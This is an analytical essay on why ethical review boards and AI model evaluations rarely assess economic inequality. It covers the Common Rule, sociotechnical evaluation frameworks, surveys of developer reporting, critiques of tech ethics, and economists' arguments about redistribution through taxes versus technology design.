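Most of the evidence about wages, profits and fares came from academic research, and none came from an ethical evaluation of the products before their release. Two kinds of formal evaluation might have covered these effects. Review boards decide whether research on people may go ahead, and AI developers test their models and publish some of the results. But the people who wrote the rules and frameworks for these evaluations limited what an evaluator has to consider, partly for good reasons, and most economic inequality falls outside those limits.

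### Review boards for research on people

In the United States, researchers who want to study people often need approval from a committee called an institutional review board. These boards apply the Common Rule, a policy that many federal agencies share. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board must find that the risks to a study's subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits they can expect and the importance of the knowledge that may result. But when it assesses the risks, it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

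Suppose a university team asks volunteers to test software that ranks job applicants. The university's ethics board will check that the volunteers have given proper consent and that their data will be safe. It will not ask which applicants would miss out on jobs if employers bought the software, though that may be the most important ethical question about it. If the team needs no volunteers, there may be no review at all. The tomato harvester would probably never have come before a board, because its developers experimented on plants and machines rather than people.

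The boards do consider fairness within a study. They must make sure that the selection of subjects is equitable, and HHS (1981) said when issuing an earlier version of the rules that researchers should justify using disproportionate numbers of poor people or members of ethnic minorities. A board therefore has to ask whether poor people bear too much of an experiment's risk, but not whether they will bear the losses when somebody applies the results.

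The exclusion came from a national commission that Congress set up in 1974 to recommend protections for research subjects. When HHS invited comments, a few people found the exclusion unclear and wanted it removed, and a few others supported it. HHS kept it and said boards should weigh only the risks and benefits of conducting the research. Its reply did not defend this limit, but objections to the neighbouring rules suggest a reason for it. Many commentators thought boards lacked the expertise to judge a study's scientific merit, and some feared for academic freedom. Boards would have much more power over what scholars may investigate if they could reject a study because of its possible influence on policy. For example, members could block research on the minimum wage because they disliked the likely conclusion.

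That is a good reason to keep the decision away from review boards, but it doesn't settle who else should consider the long-range effects. HHS dropped a proposal for boards to check a study's scientific methods because peer review already did this, but it named nobody to examine long-range effects in the boards' place. The rule is also lopsided. It is hard to judge the importance of knowledge without thinking about its uses, so in practice boards can count the hoped-for uses in a study's favour but cannot count the harmful ones against it.

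Some people want boards to consider more than research participants. SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to reduce research risks to people who are not subjects. The committee acknowledges complaints about "mission creep" but does not think they justify ignoring these people. Its proposal would protect more people, but only from the research itself. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* goes further and asks boards to assess how portable brain scanners that use AI affect society. *Beyond Research Ethics* warns that a focus on the individual participant can obscure bigger ethical issues, but it also points out that board members have limited knowledge and that some consequences are impossible to know in advance.

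### The line between a model and society

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction and explain it more fully in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, a guide they developed through workshops with experts from universities, companies, government and civil society. They separate what evaluators can test in a "base system" from what evaluators can study only among people. A base system is a model and its components, such as training data, before it has a particular application.

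The guide lists seven things to evaluate in a base system: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. Its second part covers inequality, along with the labour market, the concentration of authority and widening gaps in resources. Solaiman and colleagues explain that these effects depend heavily on how people deploy the systems. One language model may help new support agents catch up with their colleagues and also help a landlord turn away tenants, and nobody can tell from the model alone how common each use will be.

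This is a sensible way to divide the work, and the guide links each category in the first part to at least one in the second. It traces inequality partly to bias and unequal performance in base systems. Under financial costs, it notes that a model may cost more to use in some languages because its tokenizer cuts them into more pieces. An evaluator can therefore measure the extra charge for writing in Gujarati, for example, before anyone uses the model. The seven categories already include some kinds of inequality under other names.

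Effects on jobs get less attention. The guide suggests tracking unemployment, pay for particular skills and divisions between economic classes, but notes that few case studies of such evaluations exist. It also calls unemployment from automation a negative externality. Economists use this term for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in the price. The guide instead defines externalities as *unanticipated* effects. This definition does not fit the example, because a firm that buys software to replace its staff knows that some of them will lose their jobs.

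Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose three layers of evaluation instead of two in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Their main example is false information. At the capability layer, evaluators test how often a model gets facts wrong. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe the errors, and at the systemic layer, they study whether the errors damage public trust in the media. The distribution of benefits and risks belongs mainly to the systemic layer, where evaluators might compare AI use across countries or find out who captures most of its value.

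Inequality can appear at the other layers too. If a model gives worse answers in some languages, a capability test can indicate who is likely to suffer. A user study can show who a product works well for. Weidinger and colleagues think differences between user groups may foreshadow unequal effects on society. They also say developers can often still control interactions between the layers.

Weidinger and colleagues assign each layer mainly to a different party. Developers are mainly responsible for testing capabilities, and companies that build applications are mainly responsible for studying users. Governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic effects, because they know fields such as public health and can take a long view. But an outsider may need data that only the company has. The researchers who studied Uber's pricing, for example, had to get its trip records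 through drivers' legal requests. Weidinger and colleagues recognise this problem, and say that application developers are in a key position to study systemic effects with their own data on how customers use a product.

In practice, few evaluations examined systemic effects. Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most concerned capabilities. The tests for bias were also narrow. Of the 83 evaluations of how models represent groups of people, 14 measured associations between occupations and just two genders. The collection did not cover bias by social class, so a model could have passed every test and still produced output that demeaned poor people.

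### What developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough survey of what developers publish. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. The researchers searched for these between July and October 2025 and scored them on the seven categories for base systems in Solaiman and colleagues' guide.

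A report got 0 in a category if it had no evaluation and 1 if it mentioned the subject only vaguely, for instance by admitting that the model could show bias. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. After adjusting for other differences, Reuel and colleagues found that the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower for developers' reports, depending on the category.

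The gap in scores probably exaggerates how much more diligent outside evaluators are than developers. The researchers found outside work by searching for papers on each topic, and a paper about bias will nearly always describe its test for bias in detail. A developer's report has to cover a whole model and scores 0 on whatever it omits. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the test was.

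The averages for three of the largest developers show which subjects they cover.

| Average detail in developers' own reports, from 0 to 3 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and harm | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| Privacy and data | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
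| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.51 | 1.30 | 0.74 |

All three focused on offensive output and bias, and gave little information about the cost of their models or the people who label the data. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned this labour, although the developers could directly influence the workers' pay and conditions. Outsiders could not supply the missing information, because only the developers know whom they hired and what they paid.

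Reports also became less detailed over the years. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four surveyed models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. These averages cover different developers, but the researchers also saw declines within companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its most recent one. The decline was not steady, as the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

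The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. Several described commercial or political motives. One company employee said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The employee also said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulators. Another interviewee said companies kept quiet about environmental costs because they did not want to look bad.

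Other interviewees described practical problems. One found offensive content easier to define and measure than most other social effects, and another said designing new evaluation methods took an enormous amount of time. A third, at a non-profit, lacked the staff. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is. But the decline in environmental reporting is hard to explain by difficulty alone, because developers had managed such reporting before. Reuel and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the decline to changed incentives.

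Inequality is not one of the seven categories. Reuel and colleagues excluded it from their survey, together with trust, concentrated authority and effects on employment, because these depend on how a model is deployed. They wanted to judge developers on matters that developers control and can often assess without knowing how people will use the model. They add that studying a particular application requires knowledge that the developer of the underlying model often lacks.

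This choice was reasonable, because it would be unfair to mark down a developer for not reporting how a new model affects wages before anyone has used it. But a company could therefore score 3 in all seven categories without publishing anything about whether its model makes anyone richer or poorer. The survey covers a good deal about unequal treatment and some aspects of access, through the price of using a model, but it cannot show how well developers report on income or power.

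Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that bias, too, depends on context and deployment, but they include it because testing a model for skewed associations gives useful early clues. So dependence on deployment was not enough to exclude a subject. It also mattered whether evaluators had a rough test they could run on the model alone.

### Separate research and European rules

Developers do study some distributional effects, but they publish this work separately from their model reports. For example, Anthropic's economists have studied young workers, and Google DeepMind has run a trial of its tutor in Sierra Leone. These studies measure what the seven categories omit. But companies do them voluntarily and can choose which products to study and which results to publish.

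European rules mention society more explicitly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Inequality is not on this list, but signatories must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A company could examine inequality under that heading, but only if it first decided that the risk was serious enough.

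The AI Act also requires some organisations that use AI, rather than those that develop models, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Under Article 27, as adopted in 2024, they must identify the groups that a high-risk system is likely to affect and the specific harms those groups may suffer. This comes closest to an assessment of who loses. A welfare office using a system like Smart Check, for example, would have to consider the people it might wrongly investigate. But Article 27 does not require the office to work out who gains, or whether another design would do less harm.

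### Inequality or ethics

Some critics think that adding more ethical tests would not solve the problem. Sloane (2019), in *Inequality Is the Name of the Game*, argues that enthusiasm for ethics as a cure for discrimination by algorithms is a smokescreen for business as usual. She wants researchers and governments to treat such discrimination as a matter of social inequality. Her framework draws on research into how data sort people into classes, how people make design choices, and how disadvantages such as race, sex and poverty combine.

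The difference would matter for a company that finds its hiring software rejects too many women. If the company sees this as an ethical fault in a product, it may adjust the scores and stop there. If it sees the fault as part of a larger inequality, it also has to ask why its records contained so few successful women and whether the people it still rejects can find work elsewhere. Sloane is criticizing what companies and governments do in the name of ethics, not denying that inequality is an ethical matter in the ordinary sense of the word.

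Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, makes this distinction explicitly and describes how the practice falls short. He cites an analysis of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, most of which had similar principles, such as fairness and transparency. None of the guidelines came from Africa or South America. People who agree on the word "fairness" can still disagree about whether a company should equalise error rates, prices or incomes. Green adds that companies' ethics boards generally cannot veto projects, and that professional societies have little power to punish members who break their codes.

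He also thinks companies adopt ethics mainly where it suits their business. He quotes a software engineer at LinkedIn who argued that fairness is profitable, because a biased product may appeal to only one group and so limit a company's growth. That argument gives a company a reason to fix a camera that cannot follow some customers' faces, but not to change pricing like Uber's, under which the company gained by taking a larger share of expensive fares. A company that addresses inequalities only when there is a business case will tend to neglect the ones that make it money.

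The interviews by Reuel and colleagues partly support Green, since they include an admission that companies often evaluate a model only for commercial or regulatory reasons. But neither source shows that ethical work never changes a product. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru audited, for example, greatly reduced their errors although no law required it. The audit was useful even without enforcement, though public embarrassment probably helped.

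Green's other main criticism also challenges the design explanation. He argues that tech ethics focuses on individual engineers' decisions and on how to build a better product. It therefore neglects whether anyone should build the product at all, as well as the business models, monopolies and exploited workers behind it. Engineers usually cannot change a company's strategy, and those who protest often resign or are replaced.

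Green is right that a better design process will not give an engineer power over the board of directors. But part of the disagreement comes from his narrower use of the word "design", which covers engineers' decisions but not executives' choices of objective and price. Uber's varying share of the fare is both a business model and a design, so an evaluator who examines the design properly has to examine that part of the business model. A monopoly, however, belongs to the market around the product, so, as Green says, an evaluator who looks only at design would miss it.

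### The evaluators' reply

People who test AI models have two good answers to these critics. One is that some effects depend on what other people do, so a developer cannot measure them before release. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's answers alone that the AI mentor would set back struggling businesses in Kenya. That result depended on what the owners asked, which advice they followed and how their customers responded. Effects on wages are even harder to measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo needed 36 years of data to estimate the effects of automation, while a developer may release several models in a year.

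Weidinger and colleagues relate this problem to a dilemma named after David Collingridge, a scholar of technology: a technology is easy to change early on, when people know little about its effects, and harder to change by the time they know more. Software is somewhat easier to change after release than most technologies, so a developer can learn more from early users and still act on it, but only if the developer keeps measuring its effects.

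The other answer is that a narrow test is at least reliable. Laboratories that give the same model the same questions and score the answers in the same way should get similar results. But economists who forecast the model's effect on inequality may disagree even about whether inequality will rise or fall, because they make different assumptions about employers, prices and new jobs. A company could pick the forecast it liked, and a regulator could hardly hold a developer to a standard that depends on which economist made the forecast.

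But a reliable test may measure the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test for harmful stereotypes that measured how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon", which hardly anyone would consider a harmful association. Every laboratory could have obtained the same score, and it would still have been a poor measure of harm. The American hospital software is a more serious example, because testing only its predictions of cost would have given the same reassuring result each time.

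Tests can also lose their value once developers work towards them. Weidinger and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators keep some tests secret, so that developers cannot improve their scores without improving their systems. A narrow test with a known set of questions is especially easy to train for. A precise measure of something small may therefore become less accurate with use, which matters when choosing between it and a vague measure of something important.

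Evaluators can best defend their approach as a division of work. A laboratory that tests a model's answers need not also predict the labour market, just as an engineer who checks a car's brakes need not study traffic. But someone has to study the systemic effects, and part of that work will go undone if such studies remain rare and companies keep the necessary data to themselves.

### Hard to measure or not caused by the system

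The statement that inequality "depends on deployment" can mean that evaluators cannot measure the effect until people use the system, or that the effect comes from the surroundings and would be the same whatever system people used. Only the second meaning would be a reason to think the design makes no difference.

Medicine shows that a product can have effects that nobody could find by examining the product alone. Chemists cannot discover all of a drug's side effects by analysing the tablet, because these also depend on patients' bodies, their other medicines and the dose they take. Doctors may find some of them only in trials, or even after years of ordinary use. But if patients who take the drug get more headaches than similar patients who take another one, the extra headaches are an effect of the drug and not of the patients alone, even if they took years to find.

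The same holds for software. Whether evaluators can measure an inequality before release is independent of whether it differs from one design to another.

| | Differs between designs | The same for every workable design |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable before release | Extra charge for writing to a model in Gujarati | Exclusion of people who have no electricity |
| Measurable only with users | Wider gap between strong and weak Kenyan businesses | Gap between pupils with quiet and noisy homes, if no version of a tutoring app reduces it |

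The Kenyan result belongs in the left-hand column because the trial compared the chatbot with a printed guide. A test of the model alone would have missed the effect. An evaluator who left the effect out of a report on the model could fairly say that nobody had measured it yet, but not that it was unrelated to the product.

Reuel and colleagues had good reason to leave inequality out of their scores, and they do not treat its absence as evidence that a model has no effect on it. In explaining why social impacts matter, they write that these impacts differ dramatically in scale and distribution depending on how developers build their systems. This is close to saying that distribution is partly a design-level property. People who read the reports are more likely to misinterpret the omission. A hospital manager or government buyer may see a page of good results for bias and privacy and assume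 that the model has no important effect on inequality, when no one has measured it.

The boundary is also easy to confuse with a view about who should deal with inequality. Some economists would leave inequality to taxes and benefits even if developers could measure it perfectly, but a technology's design could still have caused it. The Common Rule likewise limits what review boards should consider, which does not imply that research can't have harmful long-range effects.

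A missing evaluation does not show that a system harms anyone. The assistant for support agents, for example, helped the least skilled most, and a test of its language model would not have shown that. If developers never measure who gains, they cannot show that a product has narrowed a gap, and buyers who care about inequality cannot choose it for that reason.

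## Why not leave inequality to taxes and regulation?

Buyers who care about inequality could pick whichever product design does the most good in total and then vote for taxes that share out the gains. Many economists recommend this approach to governments, because taxes and welfare payments reach almost everybody, while a fairer product helps only the people it affects.

Suppose a government is choosing between two designs for an online job centre. Design A is worth £70 million a year to a richer group and £30 million to a poorer one. Design B is worth £55 million to the richer group and £40 million to the poorer one, so it does more for the poorer group, but its total is £95 million instead of £100 million. If the government chooses A, takes £15 million a year from the richer group in tax and pays £10 million of it to the poorer group, both groups end up as well off as under B. That leaves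 £5 million a year to spend on either group or both, which, on this reasoning, the government wastes if it chooses B.

### The argument for income tax

Higher taxes can discourage work, but a government programme that gives people less as they earn more also discourages it. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, showed that taxes therefore keep their advantage when a programme's benefits depend on people's incomes.

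Their proof adjusts the tax at each level of income. Let z be what someone earns, b(z) what the programme is worth to her, and T(z) the tax she pays. The government sets the tax under design A as

T_A(z) = T_B(z) + b_A(z) − b_B(z)

If programme A is worth £200 more to someone than programme B, she pays £200 more tax under A. At every income she is as well off as she would have been under B, so she has no reason to work more or less. The government keeps the difference between the two programmes' total net benefits. Hylland and Zeckhauser conclude that it should choose programmes for their total net benefit, however much it cares about the poor.

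In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) apply the same reasoning to legal rules. Suppose high earners pay 30 percent in income tax and an inefficient legal rule takes another 1 percent of their income for the poor, so they lose 31 cents of each extra dollar they earn. If the government replaced the rule with an efficient one and raised the tax to 31 percent, high earners would work as much as before, but the waste from the old rule would disappear. In Kaplow and Shavell's main example, courts charge rich people more than the harm they cause in accidents, and poor people less. The rich then take too much care and the poor too little, which wastes an average of $250 per person.

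They add that redistribution through contracts often fails because prices adjust. If a law made a company give low-income customers a more expensive service, the company might charge them more for it.

This is a strong argument, but it does not justify every design a company chooses, because companies choose designs for profit rather than total benefit. The $24 robot in the earlier example made money for the firm but made the economy poorer, and no later transfer could recover the wasted resources. The argument also does not apply when the fairer design does not reduce the total benefit. For example, even someone who cares only about total benefit should prefer budget-splitting to Meta's own correction for biased advertising.

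The proof also needs demanding assumptions. The government must set taxes and choose programmes together, observe incomes perfectly, and be able to express every benefit as an amount of money. People with the same income must get the same benefit. Economists are still working out how far they can relax such conditions. For instance, *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) studies when a government with a good income tax should leave markets alone even though people's tastes differ.

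### When some of the money is lost

Transfers can also lose money to administration, tax evasion and unclaimed benefits. If a share λ of the money is lost, raising the poorer group from 30 to 40 under design A costs the richer group 10/(1 − λ).

| Share lost (λ) | Cost to the richer group | What it keeps under A | What it gets under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 55 |
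| 1/3 | 15 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 55 |

The poorer group has 40 in every case. If the transfer loses a fifth of the money, A with a transfer is better than B. If it loses half, B is better. The two are equally good if it loses a third, because choosing B reduces the richer group's benefit by 15 to provide 10 for the poorer one, which is also a loss of a third.

What λ includes matters a great deal. Suppose administration costs nothing, but helping the poorer group discourages work worth 10 to the richer group. If the benefits of the job centre depend on income, design B discourages that work too. The richer group then keeps 50 under A with the transfer and only 45 under B, so A is still better by 5, although half of the transferred money is lost. An evaluator who counted discouraged work against the tax but not against the design would wrongly prefer B. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge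 that people may not notice how a legal rule affects the reward for extra work. The same is presumably true of software, and if people don't notice the effect, B would discourage less work than a tax.

A fairer design has a clearer advantage if its benefits depend on skill instead of income. A version of the Kenyan AI mentor that helped weaker business owners would not necessarily become less useful to an owner as her income rose, whereas an income-based welfare payment would shrink. Hylland and Zeckhauser accept that their proof fails in such cases, because a tax office can observe people's earnings but not their ability. Many digital tools reward skill, so this exception may apply widely.

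### Why a lost wage is not like pollution

Economists who want to leave distribution to taxes still support special taxes on pollution, because pollution is an externality. If smoke from a factory ruins $40 worth of a laundry's sheets, the laundry loses $40 and nobody gains it. The factory's owner ignores this loss, so the factory makes too much smoke.

If AI reduces the market price of a translation from $100 to $60, a translator who still does the job loses $40 and her client saves $40. She may be much poorer, but the money has gone to her client. Economists sometimes call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices. In a competitive market, it is not normally a sign of waste.

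In the simplest model in Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), firms left to themselves choose the technology that produces the most. The result is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. But a Pareto efficient economy can still be extremely unequal. The case for helping the translator therefore rests on fairness, and calling her loss an externality does not strengthen it.

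Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, distinguish the profits of a new technology's inventors from the gains and losses that come through changing wages and prices. Taxes are particularly useful for the first kind of gain. If a profit is larger than the company needed to make the investment worthwhile, the government can tax the excess without discouraging the investment. In practice, though, it is hard to tell an excessive profit from a fair reward for a risky investment.

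Automation can also cause a true externality. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces its workers saves their wages but reduces demand for other firms' products, so firms collectively automate too much. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits corrects this. If a firm earns 100 by automating and 90 by keeping its workers, a 20 percent profit tax reduces these to 80 and 72, and the firm still automates. A levy of 15 on automation would reduce the earnings from automating to 85, and the firm would keep its workers. Redistributing income afterwards would make displaced workers richer but would not change the firm's decision.

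### How far economists would steer technology

Even without a true externality, a government may have reason to influence which technologies firms adopt, if it cannot transfer money freely. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a planner with unlimited and costless transfers picks the most productive technology and then shares out what it produces. A planner with no transfers has to judge each change by whom it affects. She goes on adjusting the technology until

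Σᵢ θᵢ u′(cᵢ) Δcᵢ = 0

where Δcᵢ is the change in person i's income, u′(cᵢ) is how much an extra dollar is worth to her, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives her. Suppose an innovation gives a rich man $3 and costs a poor man $2, and a dollar is worth twice as much to the poor man. With equal weights, the change is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the planner rejects it, although total income would rise by $1. With free transfers she would accept it and have the rich man pay the poor man at least $2.

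Korinek and Stiglitz think real governments are somewhere between these cases. They suggest subsidising or taxing particular kinds of innovation, directing public research, and reducing taxes on labour, which they describe as the most heavily taxed factor of production. The last proposal makes it hard to separate design from taxation, because if a tax system makes workers expensive and machines cheap, it has already influenced what engineers build.

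Their formula gives no general tax rate, because the right rate depends on who gains and how well transfers work. In the 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more where welfare systems are less efficient. Its value also rises at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but beyond some point it falls and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

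Economists who calculate a tax on robots usually get a small one. Their argument for having any tax depends on governments' limited knowledge, which makes it hard to set different income tax rates for people who earn the same amount in different jobs. Suppose a machine operator earns $800 in a 40-hour week at $20 an hour, and an engineer earns $60 an hour. If the government is very generous to people who earn $800, the engineer can work about 13 hours and collect the same support. If a robot tax raised the operator's wage to $22 and lowered the engineer's to $50, the engineer would have to work nearly 18 hours to match the operator's weekly pay. She would be less tempted to cut her hours, so the government could afford to give the operator more.

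*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which people choose routine or non-routine work when they are young and cannot change later. In the 2020 revision, the best tax on robots is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the third. The tax protects older workers who chose their jobs before robots became cheap. It falls to zero once they retire, because a permanent tax would weaken young people's incentive to learn non-routine skills. The model assumes that non-routine work is safe from automation, which looks less certain now that AI writes software and proves theorems.

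In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) also assume that everyone faces the same income tax, but they make fewer assumptions about production. They calculate the robot tax from evidence on how robots have affected wages at different points in the income distribution. They call the aim "predistribution" because the tax changes what people earn instead of redistributing income afterwards. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022) gives their published estimate as 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. An April 2022 draft gave 3.78 to 6.42 percent, so the estimate is not very firm, but a tax in either range would not stop most automation.

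| | Main condition | Size of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Transfers are costly or impossible | No general rate; depends on who gains |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older routine workers cannot change occupation | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6%, then zero |
| Costinot and Werning | Same income tax for all jobs; robots change relative wages | 1% to 3.7% |

Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax on robots may fall as they spread, even if inequality is rising, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages. An earlier version of their paper, *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018), concludes that technological progress is always welcome even if the government's taxes are imperfect. This depends on the demanding condition that the government sets those taxes as well as it can.

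These figures are not enough to decide how much to intervene in the design of AI. They come from models and data about industrial robots, and Costinot and Werning assume competitive labour markets. But the welder in the earlier example was paid $27 an hour, $7 more than she could get elsewhere. A tax of 3.7 percent would raise the cost of the wasteful robot from $24 to $24.89 an hour, and the firm would still buy it. A tax of 13 percent would raise it to $27.12, just enough to stop the purchase, while the useful robot would cost $16.95 and still replace her. So a larger tax than these models support may be justified where firms automate mainly to escape high wages.

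AI could also weaken the tax system. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages, so revenue may shrink just when more people need help. A 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 percent of national output if wages are 60 percent of output, but only 3 percent if wages fall to 10 percent. Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption, and would avoid taxes on robots and computing power as long as people remain the main consumers, because such taxes discourage investment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a consumption tax paid out as a basic income would reduce inequality, but by less than a tax aimed at computing power and robots. Even in these extreme scenarios, the economists mostly change what they would tax rather than redesigning the technology.

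### Whether anyone makes the transfer

A common reply in STS is that the transfer may never happen. In the smart-city conversation, the enthusiast left the harms to policymakers without checking that they would act. If the government in the job-centre example chooses design A and there is only an even chance that it then pays the poorer group, that group gets 35 on average, less than the guaranteed 40 under B.

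Hylland and Zeckhauser concede much of this. Their result assumes "one grand decision" covering both taxes and programmes. If different people make the two decisions independently, they say, a group that cares about distribution should pursue its distributional goals in both. They also suggest that voters may be more willing to pay for housing for the poor than to give them cash. If so, a fairer design might win political support where a cash transfer would not.

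Kaplow and Shavell give less weight to political obstacles. They doubt courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing, and legislators who dislike the result could presumably reverse it. This argument is plausible for a large and visible change, but much less so for a hospital's choice of prediction target.

Transfers don't always require a new political victory, though. An existing income tax automatically takes part of the richer group's gain, and benefits based on income rise when wages fall. The objection is strongest where the people involved share no government. An American company may profit from an AI mentor that sets back a shopkeeper in Kenya, and neither country's tax office will normally take money from the company to compensate the shopkeeper.

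### Losses that money does not repair

Critics also object that money does not make up for lost power or standing. A wheelchair user who cannot enter a courthouse does not become an equal citizen when the government sends her a cheque. A tax credit might replace the income an Uber driver lost under dynamic pricing, but she would still not know how much of each fare the company keeps. Korinek and Stiglitz partly agree. They argue that jobs also give people identity, pride and meaning, and that firms give too little weight to these because the market does not price them properly.

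The objection does not apply to every loss. People often accept less freedom at work for higher pay, which suggests that money can compensate for some loss of power. If someone has only overpaid for a service, a refund may fully compensate them.

Hylland and Zeckhauser themselves point out that an income tax cannot correct differences between people who have the same income, and many of the inequalities in digital systems raise this further problem. Suppose ten patients each earn $30,000. Design A gets five of them medical care worth $1,000 each and leaves out the other five, while design B gets all ten care worth $400 each. A has the larger total, $5,000 against $4,000, but an income tax cannot move anything from the five who got care to the five who didn't, because all ten have the same income. Hylland and Zeckhauser accept that a society that values equality should then be willing to give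 up some of the total.

This exception matters for race, sex, language and disability, because these differences exist at every level of income. A government can sometimes pay people directly, as it does with disability allowances, but only if it can identify those who lost. The Black patients whom the hospital software ranked too low did not know it, and tax records could not have identified them. In such cases, the economists' own reasoning supports correcting the design.

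### Who votes for redistribution

A technology might also weaken the people who would demand redistribution, such as the union McCormick fought with his moulding machines. Korinek and Stiglitz find that where workers have bargaining power, profit-seeking firms will choose technology that makes those workers easier to replace, even if it is less efficient. If unions also campaign for higher taxes on the rich, a machine that destroys a union removes some of the pressure for redistribution.

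But people who lose their jobs can still vote, and they may become angrier. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) cites the American populist movement of the 1890s as a case of technological disruption leading to demands for redistribution. The movement's candidate, William Jennings Bryan, lost the presidential election of 1896, so demanding redistribution does not guarantee it. Workers in the Industrial Revolution did eventually get labour laws and social insurance, but too late for many of them.

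This reply has the least evidence of the three. Showing that a design weakened support for redistribution would require comparing the politics of similar places that adopted different designs, and the cases here include no such comparison. The claim is more believable about a particular union or workplace than about a whole electorate.

### Using law to change designs

Designs often change because of regulation, so people who blame bad regulation for inequality aren't denying that design matters, though they are sometimes treated as if they were. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 required new public buildings and newly purchased city buses to be accessible to people in wheelchairs. Meta changed how it delivers housing advertisements because of a legal settlement.

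Kaplow and Shavell's criticism also largely doesn't apply to accessibility rules. They object to rules that move money from rich to poor less efficiently than a tax would. A ramp helps rich and poor wheelchair users alike, and an income tax could not get either of them into the building. The criticism applies better to a rule meant to narrow the gap between rich and poor customers by forcing every company to offer a worse product.

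The best way to correct an inequality is therefore not always to change what caused it. A 60-year-old tomato picker may have lost her job because of a harvester, but a pension would probably help her more than a slower machine. Conversely, the hospital software did not cause the unequal spending on patients, but changing its prediction target was still a good way to correct some of the effects.

Sometimes one remedy is not enough, because a redesign helps only people who use the system afterwards. If Robodebt's programmers had replaced income averaging with a correct calculation in 2019, people would have stopped receiving false bills, but those who had already paid would still have needed refunds.

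## What would an evaluation of design for inequality have to do?

Refunds and pensions can be the right remedy whatever caused a loss, but to choose sensibly between paying people and redesigning a system, we need to know how much a redesign would achieve. To find out, an evaluator has to ask whether the system should exist and list the feasible alternatives, including at least one that doesn't use a computer. The evaluator then has to identify the groups affected and compare what happens to them in realistic settings. Someone must also have the power to change or stop the design, and the evaluator has to check it again after release.

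Hiring software is a useful test case for this evaluation. Sellers already advertise that their products have passed bias audits, so an employer could easily believe that someone has done the evaluation.

### A hiring screen, step by step

Suppose a company that runs call centres gets thousands of applications a year. It is thinking of buying software that scores one-way video interviews, in which applicants answer recorded questions alone.

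Whether the screen should exist depends partly on whether it works. Narayanan (2025) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that, as far as he knows, no seller of such tools has let outsiders audit whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested one, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. If a score has nothing to do with the job, equalising its errors between groups only spreads arbitrary rejections more evenly. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use these screens for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build them. Poorer people therefore bear most of the harm, and a fairness measure that compares applicants for the same job cannot detect this.

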